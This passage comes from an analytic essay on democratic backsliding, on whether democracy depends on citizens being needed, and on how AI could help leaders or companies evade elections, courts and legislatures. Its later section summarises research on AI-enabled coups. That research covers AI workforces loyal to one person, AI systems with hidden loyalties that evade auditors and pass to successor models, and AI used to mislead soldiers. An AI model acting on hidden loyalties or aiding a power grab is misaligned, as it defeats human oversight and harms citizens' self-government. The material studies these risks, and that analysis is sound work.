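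It is hard to say how long the change in Congress will last. The president's party controlled both chambers in 2025, and legislators often scrutinize a president from their own party less. Oversight could recover quickly if voters elected the other party. But Congress may also have to restrain a president who wants AI companies' technology for other purposes, which is difficult when most of its members owe their seats to the president's supporters.

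### Is the worldwide decline real?

Some political scientists think the global retreat is partly an illusion. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng looked at evidence that takes little judgement to record and found hardly any decline in the decade or so before 2021. They reasoned that leaders who undermine democracy mostly want to stay in power, so if more of them were succeeding, governments should be losing fewer elections.

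Ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since around 2000, and winners' shares of votes and legislative seats have, if anything, shrunk. Leaders reached a term limit 234 times between 2000 and 2018. They tried to get around it 60 times and succeeded 34 times. These attempts didn't become more common, and all of them took place in countries that were already authoritarian or partly so. The evidence on the press is mixed, since governments jailed more journalists but murders of journalists fell after about 2008.

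Little and Meng suspect that falling democracy scores reflect changes in the experts who assign them more than changes in the world. In their model, the change in a country's score is the real change plus any change in a bias that all experts share. V-Dem's statistical corrections can detect one harsh expert among several lenient ones, but they rely on each expert's standards staying the same over time. If years of alarming news made every expert gloomier at once, comparing the experts with each other wouldn't reveal it. Press and academic interest in backsliding did grow greatly in the 2010s. Little and Meng also wonder whether worries about Trump's first term affected the judgement of experts based in the United States, though V-Dem says that 61% of its experts were born or live in the country they mainly rate.

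Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, who include V-Dem's leading researchers, tested for this pessimism in several ways. General pessimism should lower scores nearly everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 only 32 countries clearly declined, while 11 improved and more than 100 showed no clear change. The declines also varied by topic, with scores falling in many countries for censorship but mostly not for vote-buying.

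Another of their tests looked at how experts revised their old ratings, which V-Dem allows. An expert who had grown more pessimistic might decide that earlier scores were too generous. Fewer than 1.4% of the experts changed their old ratings on any given question in 2019 or later, and those who did were not consistently more negative.

These results are evidence against the simplest version of the bias hypothesis, in which every score drifts down together. They are weaker evidence against a subtler version, in which experts become gloomier only about countries in the news, and only on questions that leave room for judgement. Censorship is harder to observe than vote-buying in some countries, so bias could also produce some of the unevenness. An expert can also judge the present more harshly without changing a rating from 2005. Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge that their model probably couldn't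 correct for a shift shared by all of a country's experts.

They are more persuasive when they criticise the alternative. Little and Meng summarised their evidence in an "objective index", the average of 12 indicators. China had a perfect score on this index from 1982 to 2017, including 1989, when the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. China has data for only four of the indicators, and its constitution had term limits until 2018. Turkey's best year was 1980, when the army seized power. Little and Meng had warned that the index was meant for global averages, not individual countries, and random errors would tend to cancel out in an average. But Knutsen and colleagues found that data were more likely to be missing for countries whose V-Dem scores were falling, so the average probably leaves out some of the decline.

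In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng grant that their data give only a partial picture, and that better records on civil liberties might reveal substantial backsliding. They never denied backsliding in particular countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela. They also point out that the two sides disagree little about the averages. Expert ratings show a modest decline in recent years, and the objective index is nearly flat.

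In a commentary at the back of V-Dem's 2026 report, four of the project's five principal investigators call some of its conclusions about the global decline of democracy overstated. They object to its emphasis on population-weighted averages, its arbitrary cut-offs between types of state, and its language. All four also signed the reply to Little and Meng, so they trust the data but dispute the report's interpretation.

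Most plausibly, the average country has become slightly less democratic, while several very populous countries have become much less so. Nord and colleagues report that the average, counting each country equally, has been clearly below its peak since 2020, which weakens the older objection that the drop was within the margin of error. The drop in American scores also came after Little and Meng wrote. Their worry about news coverage seems most reasonable for the United States, since no government gets more attention, but the dismissals of inspectors general and the lawsuits against states did happen.

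Little and Meng ask why leaders haven't been winning more elections if they have been weakening the courts and the press, and the question remains unanswered. Perhaps fewer leaders are trying to weaken these checks than the headlines suggest, or perhaps many are trying and voters are punishing them for it. The second explanation would support the argument that democracy protects people, because it would mean that elections still work after other checks have started to fail.

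### How often democracies survive

Wealth is the best-known predictor of whether a democracy lasts. Przeworski and Fernando Limongi's *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997) studied the period from 1950 to 1990 and found that roughly one in eight democracies failed each year in countries where income per person was below $1,000, in 1985 dollars. The risk fell steadily as income rose. No democracy had ever failed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when income per person there was $6,055, or around $18,000 in today's money. Democracies above that income had survived for a combined 736 years, while 39 of the 69 poorer democracies had failed. Przeworski and Limongi concluded that getting richer keeps democracies alive but doesn't turn dictatorships into democracies.

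Hungary was well above their line when V-Dem later stopped classing the country as a democracy. But breakdowns in rich countries are still rare. Daniel Treisman's *How Great Is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023) estimates the risk of breakdown from the historical record and finds it very low for rich countries with long experience of democracy, including the United States. Most of the recent failures were in poorer or newer democracies, where some failures would be expected based on earlier history.

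A low yearly risk can still add up. A country with a 0.5% chance of losing its democracy each year has about a 10% chance of losing it within 20 years and a 39% chance within a century. Estimates like Treisman's also cover only complete breakdown, so a country could lose most of the limits on its president, as V-Dem's experts think the United States has begun to do, and still be counted as a democracy.

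A democracy's prospects look much worse once it has started to decline, but how much worse depends on which cases are counted. Of the 28 democracies on Nord and colleagues' current list of declining countries, 15 have already become autocracies. Yet they also report that about 70% of declines during the latest wave eventually reversed. The list of current declines leaves out countries that have already recovered, so it overstates how often decline ends in autocracy. The 70% figure probably makes decline look less harmful than it is, since it includes countries that lost their democracy before regaining it. V-Dem also counts Thailand as a reversal, although the country has gone from military rule to somewhat freer elections without becoming a democracy.

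Some democracies have recovered fairly recently. Brazil's voters removed Jair Bolsonaro in 2022 after one term, and a court later convicted him of attempting a coup. In 2023 a coalition defeated Poland's ruling party, which had weakened the courts and taken over public broadcasting during its eight years in power. Mauritius fell just below V-Dem's line for democracy in 2023, voted in a new government the next year and was a democracy again by 2025. But recovery is often incomplete. Poland's score is still lower than it was in 2015, because the new government has struggled to undo what the old one did. Zambians voted out an authoritarian president in 2021, but the next government also turned on its critics, and V-Dem again counts the country as an autocracy.

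Most reversals of democratic decline happen around the end of a leader's first term, before the leader has time to replace enough judges and election officials. They are also more likely when the opposition is united and many people keep protesting peacefully. So an election can rescue a failing democracy, but usually with help from people who can organise, strike or refuse to carry out orders.

It therefore matters why wealth protects democracies. If the reason is simply that comfortable people have less to fight over, AI that made countries richer should make their democracies safer. But the governments and businesses of rich countries have so far also needed millions of skilled workers. If democracy has survived because those workers were hard to do without, AI that replaced them could make a country richer while removing what protected its democracy.

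## Does democracy depend on people being needed?

Many scholars think that states gave ordinary people rights because states needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If so, AI that could do the work, generate the tax revenue and guard the borders would remove rulers' reason for putting up with elections. This dependence theory is the most serious objection to relying on democracy for protection from AI. A constitution can give everyone a vote regardless of what they produce, but it can't by itself make the people who control the money and the weapons respect the result.

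### What states need from citizens

States depend on people even when nobody votes. A dictator's secret police, for example, needs officers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence gives people an implicit influence that may well matter more than elections. They also think people underestimate this influence because no state has ever existed without it.

Democracies rely on their citizens' cooperation. Most people pay their taxes without being inspected, and no government could inspect everyone. States also benefit from investing in their citizens, because educated people produce more and pay more tax. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the need for educated citizens helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies about two generations after their dictatorships began investing in schools.

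If AI systems produced most of a country's income, a finance minister could raise more money by approving a power station for data centres than by improving schools. Even well-meaning governments might welcome the change. Rival states would gain an advantage by automating faster, AI administration would be cheaper, and AI officials wouldn't take bribes or build a following of their own. Citizens would then contribute little, so a government would lose less by taking away their liberties.

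But elected politicians have another reason to look after citizens, because they want to win elections. A party that lets voters go hungry should lose to one that promises to feed them, whether or not the voters have jobs. Losing implicit influence is therefore dangerous mainly if it lets someone end or rig elections and makes doing so worthwhile.

### Why a rich elite would share power

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson argue that when the rich people who control a dictatorship let everyone else vote, even though voters are sure to tax them, they do so because citizens can threaten to revolt.

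In their model, the elites receive a share θ of national income. Citizens can revolt and divide all the income among themselves, but a revolution destroys a share μ of it. Citizens get 1 − θ of the original income if they don't revolt and 1 − μ if they do, so they gain from revolt whenever the elites' share is larger than the share a revolution would destroy (θ > μ).

Elites would lose everything in a revolution, so they want to prevent one. The cheapest way is to promise higher taxes on themselves. But people can usually threaten revolt only for a short time, such as after a lost war or during a depression, and elites can cut taxes again once the threat has passed. Citizens who foresee this won't believe the promise. The right to vote is a more credible offer because it lets citizens set taxes in later years, when they can no longer threaten revolt.

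The elites can also use force. Repression kills people, destroys property and can bring sanctions, as it did for South Africa in the 1980s. If promises won't work, the elites concede democracy when it would satisfy the citizens and leave the elites better off than repression would.

Small concessions may also be riskier than large ones. Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) point out in *Democratization or Repression?* that a small concession can reveal weakness. Tocqueville thought Louis XVI made this mistake in 1789, when he called the Estates-General and so invited every village in France to discuss its grievances.

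The following illustration uses invented numbers. Total income is 100, and the elites are so few that they get back almost none of the money the government redistributes. As in the earlier voting example, a tax at rate t wastes t²/2 of all income, so the majority chooses a tax rate equal to the elites' share of income.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Elites' income | 39 | 67 |
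| Citizens' income | 61 | 33 |
| Citizens' income after a revolt that destroys 35 | 65 | 65 |
| Citizens' income in a democracy | 69 | 55 |
| Cost of democracy to the elites | 15 | 45 |
| Cost of repression to the elites | 25 | 5 |

Before automation, citizens would gain 4 by revolting. Suppose the elites promise to redistribute as much as a democracy would, and citizens see a one in three chance that they will keep their word. The promise is then worth about 63.5 to citizens, which isn't enough to stop a revolt. Democracy gives citizens 69. The elites would lose 15 under democracy and 25 through repression, so they let people vote.

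After automation, the elites receive two-thirds of all income, so a democratic majority would take far more from them. Machines also make repression cheap. Democracy now costs the elites nine times as much as repression, so they choose repression.

Greater inequality also makes revolt more attractive, which has the opposite effect. The citizens' gain from revolt has risen from 4 to 32. But this gives them leverage only if repression might fail, and in the basic model it never does. Even if it could fail, and the elites would then lose everything, they would still prefer repression to losing 45 unless the chance of failure reached almost two in three. Democracy might also no longer prevent revolt, since citizens would get 55 from voting and 65 from revolt.

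The table holds the damage from revolt constant, which may be wrong. A revolt might do less damage if AI systems kept running throughout. People might also gain almost nothing from it if the owners could disable those systems from abroad.

In the lecture slides *Political Economy of Institutions and Development*, Acemoglu (2024) concludes from the model that dictatorships become democracies only at intermediate levels of inequality. In a fairly equal country, citizens would gain too little from a revolt to threaten one. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Singapore has had little pressure to democratise. In a very unequal country, such as South Africa under apartheid, the rich have too much to lose from majority rule to accept it. Automation could move rich countries towards this high level of inequality.

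Those countries are already democracies, but their elites can make a similar calculation about whether to overthrow democracy. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that very unequal societies have trouble keeping democracy because redistribution gives elites a reason to support a coup.

### Does the history fit?

Politicians who extended the vote sometimes admitted that they feared revolution. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, opposed universal suffrage and told Parliament that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In Sweden, crowds surrounded the parliament building during the final vote on the 1866 reform, and a strike preceded the reform of 1909. Argentina adopted the secret ballot in 1912 after years of unrest.

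Examples like these are easy to select, and Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that white men in the United States got the vote with relatively little conflict. A statistical study by the economists Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, which Acemoglu discusses in his lectures, found that European countries extended the vote more when revolution seemed more likely. Aidt and Jensen measured the threat by revolutionary events in other countries, which a government couldn't have caused by its own reforms. But a revolution abroad can spread democratic ideas as well as fear, so this doesn't fully isolate the effect of the threat.

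Other economists think some elites wanted more voters. When few people can vote, politicians can win by doing favours for small groups, and the rich may end up paying for them. A larger electorate makes this harder and encourages politicians to offer services that benefit everyone. If this is why some elites supported reform, their reason could still apply after automation.

### From farms to factories to data centres

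Democracy spread at about the same time as industry, and Acemoglu and Robinson's theory helps to explain why. Aristocrats owned land, which kept its value during unrest but which a new government could easily divide among peasants. A government couldn't divide a car plant among its workers without ruining it, and the owner could threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factories also needed workers who could read and would turn up every day. Strikes and street fighting therefore hurt industrialists more than landowners, and industrialists had less to fear from democracy.

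Full automation could undo much of this. The owner of an automated company wouldn't benefit from public schools or from good relations with workers. Taking wealth from the rich might also be less disruptive, because a government can divide shares in a data centre without stopping the machines. If nearly everyone lived on welfare payments or investments, the fortunes of the rich would look less like a reward for effort, and voters might demand a larger share of them. Democracy may therefore have flourished in an unusual period between industrialisation and automation, when elites needed people and had relatively little to fear from them.

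The comparison with landowners is imperfect because AI companies can move their profits abroad and build their next data centres in another country. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies that this should make owners more tolerant of democracy, since voters can't take as much from them. But the same tax avoidance could leave the median voter poorer than before AI, and democracy might then survive partly because it had become too weak to threaten the owners' wealth.

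In their 2006 book, Acemoglu and Robinson were optimistic about democracy. One of their main reasons was that education and skills were becoming more important relative to land and machines, which they expected to narrow the gap between elites and citizens in many countries. But their theory gives a much gloomier forecast if AI makes most skills worthless. Even in 2006, they thought democracies might do less for the majority as trade unions declined.

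*Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026), a more recent review of this literature, finds that economic development, mass armies and the need for educated workers all helped democracy to emerge. Democracies then lasted partly because they tended to get richer, win wars and make better decisions than dictatorships. Von Knebel argues that AI could weaken each of these advantages, and that better decision-making is probably the most likely to disappear. Soviet planners couldn't process enough information to run an economy centrally, but a future dictator with AI might be able to.

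The Soviet example may be less worrying than it seems. Factory managers lied to the planners because they feared punishment for missing their targets, so faster computers would have used the same false information. To fix this, AI would have to replace the managers as well, or at least watch them closely. The evidence that democracies are better at innovation is mixed. Von Knebel cites a study of 132 countries that found autocracies less innovative, but also two that found no such link.

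Von Knebel's review collects theories without testing them, and the theories don't always agree. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries where many citizens own guns aren't more democratic than others. That is a weak objection to Acemoglu and Robinson, since general strikes and large crowds can threaten a government without many guns. Von Knebel also reports that economic development makes a democracy less likely to start declining, but doesn't help it recover once it has. AI-driven growth might therefore do little for democracies that are already declining.

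### What oil-rich states show

Oil-rich states are the nearest thing to a test of the dependence theory, because their governments can get most of their money without taxing people's work. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. This was also true outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not.

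Ross found at least some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out jobs and benefits, so people have less reason to demand a say. They can also spend more on police and soldiers. And oil can make a country rich without giving its people the education and specialised jobs that usually help them organise. All of these could apply to a country that lived on income from AI.

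Oil dependence can also be a result of bad government. A dictator who ruins a country's farms and factories leaves oil as almost the only thing it can export. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by following individual countries from 1800 to 2006. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their income from natural resources grew.

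Andersen and Ross replied that the effect of oil changed in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over their oil industries and began collecting the money themselves. Andersen and Ross found that oil-rich dictatorships have been less likely to become democracies since then. This seems to be a good explanation of why a study of two centuries would find little effect, but it also means the evidence for harm comes from only a few decades.

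Even in recent decades, oil hasn't always prevented democracy. Smith and Waldner note in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the major oil producers Indonesia and Mexico became democracies around the end of the twentieth century, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Venezuela later lost its democracy under Hugo Chávez and his successor, and oil money helped Chávez stay popular while he weakened the courts.

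Norway is the most encouraging example. All adults there could vote by 1913, more than fifty years before the country found oil in the North Sea. The government now owns an enormous investment fund built from oil profits, and Norway is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. This suggests that a country with strong institutions can keep them after it becomes rich from something other than work. But oil and gas make up only around a fifth of Norway's economy in a typical year, and Norwegians still do most of the work and pay high taxes, so the example doesn't show what happens when a democracy doesn't need its people.

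The Gulf monarchies are closer to that situation. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up most of the workforce, so the state depends little on its own citizens. Citizens receive generous benefits but can't vote their rulers out, which is much like relative disempowerment. Von Knebel thinks such autocracies could be especially stable in a world with advanced AI, because they would be popular. But these countries were never democracies, so they don't show that citizens lose rights they already have when the state stops needing them.

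AI income differs from oil income because oil fields can't move to another country and governments own many of them. AI profits go mainly to private companies, as oil profits in poor countries once did, so for now they don't make governments independent of taxpayers. That could change if governments taxed AI heavily to support people who had lost their jobs. This policy would best protect people's incomes, but it would also make the state less dependent on them.

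In other respects, AI is probably more dangerous than oil. Oil states still need human soldiers and workers, even if many of the workers are foreign. AI could replace both while also providing the state with income.

### Soldiers and the vote

Several researchers think that mass armies did more for democracy than factories did. From the nineteenth century, railways let states move and supply armies of millions, which they could raise only by conscripting ordinary men. Von Knebel cites the economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, who argue that the vote was a way to repay these men. Soldiers had reason to fear that a government would break its promise of a better life once the war was won, and the vote let them enforce that promise. Governments also had to raise taxes to pay for wars, and taxpayers wanted a say in return.

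The timing often fits, since most European countries adopted universal suffrage around major wars. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to soldiers from the age of 19, but took it away from most conscientious objectors for five years. In Sweden, which introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote".

But other cases don't fit this pattern. Prussia conscripted men for decades without giving them an equal vote, and the Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history without free elections. More than a million black Americans served in the Second World War, yet southern states kept most black citizens from voting until the 1960s. New Zealand let women vote in 1893, when it didn't need them to fight. Wars also weaken governments and lead to workers' protests, so it is hard to tell whether governments extended the vote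 out of gratitude to soldiers or fear of revolution.

The end of mass armies is better evidence about whether rights last. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973, and France and Germany later ended compulsory service too. None of these countries took the vote away from the young men it no longer needed as soldiers, and hardly anyone suggested it. Even if the need for soldiers helped people win the vote, they kept it when that need ended. This is good evidence against a simple version of the dependence theory, although all four countries still needed these men as workers and taxpayers.

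### Can rights outlast the need for people?

People who trust democracy can accept that elites conceded it for selfish reasons and still expect it to last, since rights may outlast the purpose for which they were granted. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves explain why democracy tends to persist. People form parties, unions and other organisations to make use of it, and they will fight to keep what they have built. The majority may also gain more control over the army than it had under the old regime.

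Habit and law also help sustain democracy. Most officials obey the courts without regularly asking whether it is in their interest. Even a selfish general has reason to respect an election if she expects the other generals to, since she doesn't want to be the only one who joins a coup. When the official vote count is announced, all the generals learn at the same time whom the others will probably obey. Democracy can survive this way even if none of the generals needs the voters for anything.

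*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum post that defends the dependence theory, replies that courts, parties and civil society get much of their strength from economic and military conditions. It recommends asking who owns the productive assets, how far the state depends on ordinary people's work and taxes, and how many people must cooperate before a government can use force. This last question matters most for the generals, because if one person could command an automated army, it would no longer matter what the other generals expected.

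Elites can also leave formal rights in place and work around them, as in the earlier model of captured democracy. In the simplest version in Acemoglu's lectures, they invest just enough in political power to get the economic institutions they want as often as they would under a dictatorship. They invest more when there are fewer of them, as there would be if a few people owned most of the AI industry, because each then gets a larger share of the benefit. But if democracy limits how much power they can gain this way, citizens get their way more often than under a dictatorship.

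The ideal way to decide between dependence and persistence would be to look at groups or countries that lost their economic or military importance after gaining the vote. Retired people, former conscripts and Norwegians all kept their rights, which supports persistence. Hungarian employers were short of workers for much of the time Orbán was weakening the country's democracy, so being economically useful didn't protect Hungarians' political rights. China also relies on hundreds of millions of workers but doesn't let them choose their leaders.

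These cases show that states can need people without giving them political rights, and that a group can keep its rights after the state stops needing it for a particular purpose. No established democracy has yet been able to do without nearly all of its citizens at once. The dependence theory therefore seems better at explaining how voting rights spread to many people than at predicting when people would lose them. Its most plausible warning is that democracies could keep working for years after people lost their leverage, but citizens would be much less able to resist a leader who refused to accept an election result.

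### How much the United States still needs its workers

Advanced AI hasn't yet made American workers unnecessary. Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing the country's goods and services.

Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of the American economy at around 60%, and say it has been remarkably stable for over a century. They use a broader measure, which includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, so the two figures don't conflict. The employee figure includes the pay of executives and AI researchers, who have more leverage than most workers.

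A national strike would still bring the United States to a halt, and individual income taxes and payroll taxes provided over four-fifths of federal revenue in 2024. By either measure, the American government depends on its people far more than an oil monarchy does.

People at the start of their careers might lose their leverage first. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to invest less in human skills for tasks that AI may soon do. Employers can also automate without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave.

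Workers who fear dismissal can join a union or threaten to strike while their employer still needs them. Graduates who never get a first job cannot strike and have no colleagues to organise with, though they can still vote.

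## Could AI let a leader or a company get round elections, courts and legislatures?

In long-established democracies, leaders and officers who have tried to take power by force have usually failed because too many soldiers and officials refused to help. If AI could do the work of those soldiers and officials, their refusal might no longer stop a takeover.

### Why coups are rare in established democracies

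In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle broadcast an order to soldiers not to obey them. Conscripts heard him on transistor radios, many units refused to join, and the revolt collapsed within a week. In December 2024, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. Many soldiers held back, enough legislators got inside to vote against the decree, and Yoon withdrew it about six hours after announcing it.

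Civilian officials sometimes refuse orders too. In October 1973, Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the uproar helped end Nixon's presidency ten months later.

Coups are fairly common worldwide. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups between 1945 and early 2026, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempts, of which just under half succeeded. Only about a dozen of the attempts took place in Europe.

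Powell and Thyne count an event as a coup attempt only if soldiers or other members of the state elite openly and illegally try to unseat the current leader. They count the attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. This definition excludes Yoon, who was already president, and would exclude the head of an AI company, who holds no state office. Their figures therefore cover only one of the ways someone could use AI to seize power.

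According to *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a statistical analysis, there have been 491 coup attempts since 1950. That is an average of about one per country every 25 years, but Bolivia had 23 and Argentina had 20, while many democracies had none.

The same analysis explains why attempts are rare but often succeed. Plotters risk prison, exile or death if they fail, so they act only when they think they have a good chance. For example, a general who considers failure three times as bad as success is good will act only if she thinks her chance of success is above 75%. If she expects most of the army to refuse, she won't try. AI that made success more likely would lead more people to try, so the low rate of past attempts would be a poor guide to the future.

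### What AI would change

The most detailed account of how AI could help someone seize power is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider AI that is better than top human experts at the skills a coup requires, such as planning and cyber operations, and robots that can replace soldiers. They identify three dangers, which could occur together.

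| Danger | Check it would weaken | What AI would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| An AI workforce loyal to one leader | Soldiers, officials and employees who refuse unlawful orders | Most of these people's jobs, including physical work |
| AI systems with hidden loyalties | Auditors, legislators and courts that oversee the systems | AI research without human staff, while hiding its aims from experts |
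| Exclusive access to the best AI | Opposition parties, rival companies and other branches of government | Better planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons research than any human expert |

A government could acquire a loyal AI workforce before anyone planned a coup, because leaders prefer obedient subordinates. In one of Forethought's examples, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The designers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which comes first. The omission might not matter until a head of state gives an illegal order, perhaps years later.

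Robot soldiers might have to decide which orders are legal when a president and a supreme court each accuse the other of breaking the law, and it would be hard to write a good rule for this. They could also know less about the situation than human soldiers do, and a commander could give them false reports. Training them to obey the court wouldn't fully solve the problem, because they would then also obey judges who declared themselves the government, a ruling that human soldiers would probably ignore.

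Leaders have a selfish reason to want strict rules on AI, since their successors would inherit the same AI systems. Forethought notes that George Washington and most later presidents chose not to seek a third term before the law required it. But a leader who doesn't expect to have a successor lacks that selfish reason, and it would take only one such leader to get round elections, courts and legislatures.

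An AI system with a hidden loyalty would seem to follow the law while serving someone else, most likely the head of the company that built it. Researchers have already trained models to behave well until they see a particular cue, but these models follow a fixed script. A system with a hidden loyalty would have to work out what the person it served wanted in situations nobody had foreseen. Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to put such a loyalty into a leading model without the company's staff noticing.

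That would change if AI systems did the company's research, because an executive would no longer have to share the secret with any employees. A model with a hidden loyalty could also build the same loyalty into its successors. By the time an army tested the systems it was buying, the loyalty might have been passed down through several generations of models. Detection methods should improve too, but auditors could still miss a hidden loyalty if the company had much better AI than they did or wouldn't show them how it trained its models.

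Exclusive access would be dangerous because of how much work AI could do. Forethought estimates that an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of human-level AI workers by 2030. The range is wide partly because estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain differ by a factor of 10,000. Each worker could also be faster than a person. One that thought ten times as fast and never stopped would do 30 eight-hour days of work every day. An opposition party without similar help would have little hope of keeping up with a president who had it.

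### An officer, an executive or an elected leader

Military officers, company executives and elected leaders could all use AI to seize power, but they would need different things from it. Officers who plan a coup today need some units to act and the rest to stay in their barracks. If machines did most of the fighting and obeyed one person, that person would not need this cooperation from soldiers.

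AI could also help plotters who depend on human soldiers, by changing what each officer expects the others to do. De Gaulle's broadcast worked partly because every soldier knew the others had heard it. In another of Forethought's examples, most of an army takes advice from a single AI system, and plotters who control it use it to tell everyone the coup has already succeeded. This would require much less advanced technology than robot soldiers.

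A company executive would need the most help from AI to overthrow a government. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates its own research, replaces its employees and raises trillions of dollars to build factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make weapons and takes over. For this to work, the company would need a huge lead over its rivals, and the government would have to ignore the factories until it could no longer stop the company.

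Companies have had armies before. The East India Company had around 200,000 soldiers by the early nineteenth century and ruled much of India. It lost India to the British government in 1858, after many of its soldiers mutinied. Robots wouldn't mutiny for the soldiers' reasons, so a company's robot army would be more dangerous. But the East India Company built its army thousands of miles from London, while an American AI company would probably have to build one where the world's most powerful military could see it.

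Elected leaders need the least help from AI to get round these checks, because they already run the government. The leaders of Hungary and El Salvador removed checks without it. Forethought points out that governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they don't have enough staff. For example, a tax office that can audit only one person in a hundred has to choose whom to audit. With cheap AI, it could audit everyone who gave money to the opposition, and each audit might be legal.

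A leader could also replace civil servants with AI and present this as a way to save money. If those civil servants ran elections, the public would lose people who might have refused to falsify a result or told a newspaper about it. Such gradual changes are harder to resist than a coup and don't require robots or a secret army, so an elected leader seems the most likely of the three to succeed and could start well before the others.

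Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but thinks precautions could make it very low. It gives no numerical probabilities. These are the researchers' judgements, made without a close precedent. Every past plotter needed human help, so the historical coup rate isn't enough to determine the risk.

### When elections continue but matter less

Hadshar also thinks a small group could gain control without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes a future United States in which the candidate who offers people the nicest material benefits wins each election. Voters accept this because they are getting rich. A handful of people decide the country's foreign policy and what to invest in, and shape what everyone else sees and believes.

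AI could let a leader or a company get round elections, courts and legislatures partly by outpacing them. Hadshar argues that today's checks and balances evolved over centuries to suit human speeds and abilities, and may not work once a few people have vast AI workforces. Laws already take years to pass. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. If AI made everything else happen ten times as fast, a law that took three years to pass would face thirty years of change at today's pace. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, suggests that whether elections still matter could become more important than who wins them.

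Small groups already make many of the decisions on Hadshar's list. Voters don't set interest rates, and few of them know much about trade negotiations. This is compatible with democracy as long as voters can elect someone who will take the decisions back. Her scenario would be a loss of democracy only if a majority that wanted something different could no longer get it.

Voters could check, though slowly, whether elections still affect policy. Suppose a party promises to limit the power of AI companies and wins. If policy changes, the election mattered. If several parties in a row win on that promise, and each time their ministers conclude from their AI advisers' advice that it can't be done, voters should start to worry. But some promises are unworkable, so one broken promise wouldn't prove much.

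Free elections would give people some protection in Hadshar's scenario, because if the ruling group stopped paying for benefits, a rival could win votes by offering them. Members of the group might also fall out, and the losers would have good reason to tell voters what the group was doing. So the scenario is most plausible if the group is united and can control what people learn about it. Otherwise, elections would probably protect people's incomes for quite a long time, even if they gave people little say over anything else.

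### How facial recognition affected protest in China

No one has data on how superhuman AI affects politics, but researchers have studied how a government uses simpler AI against protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares 9,267 news reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with local police purchases of facial-recognition systems. The unrest included protests, political demands and threats such as boycotts. The purchase records came from a database of about three million government contracts.

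Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

It was harder to find out whether the systems worked. Police buy more of them where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look useless, or even make it seem to increase unrest. To avoid this problem, the researchers used local weather and unrest elsewhere in China to predict how much unrest each prefecture would have. A thunderstorm, for instance, might keep people at home while others protest elsewhere. The researchers then tested whether these predictions were less accurate where the police already had a lot of facial recognition.

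In a prefecture with an average amount of facial recognition, weather that raised predicted unrest by one standard deviation raised actual unrest by 0.92. Where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, the same weather raised unrest by only 0.69, about a quarter less. When police also had more high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by more than half. Cameras alone didn't reduce the effect. AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect either, which suggests that the results aren't just due to some places having richer or more modern governments.

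Although the weather is random, police don't buy facial recognition at random, so the places that bought more of it may have differed in some other way that reduced unrest. The basic result for facial recognition alone has only borderline statistical significance, although it is stronger when the researchers adjust for population. Censorship could have kept some protests out of the news, but the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. Beraja and colleagues don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

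Even so, this is good evidence that AI can weaken protest, one of citizens' main sources of leverage. It also shows AI reducing a government's need for people. Police forces hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs. Officers at desks are less likely to face a crowd and have to decide whether to obey an order to clear it.

AI companies that won police contracts after local unrest also benefited. They had released about 49% more software products two years later, including products for ordinary businesses, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Companies in a democracy could also profit from selling surveillance to the police, which would give them a reason to lobby for more of it. But democracies have courts and newspapers that can object, and a study of China can't show how effective their objections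 would be.

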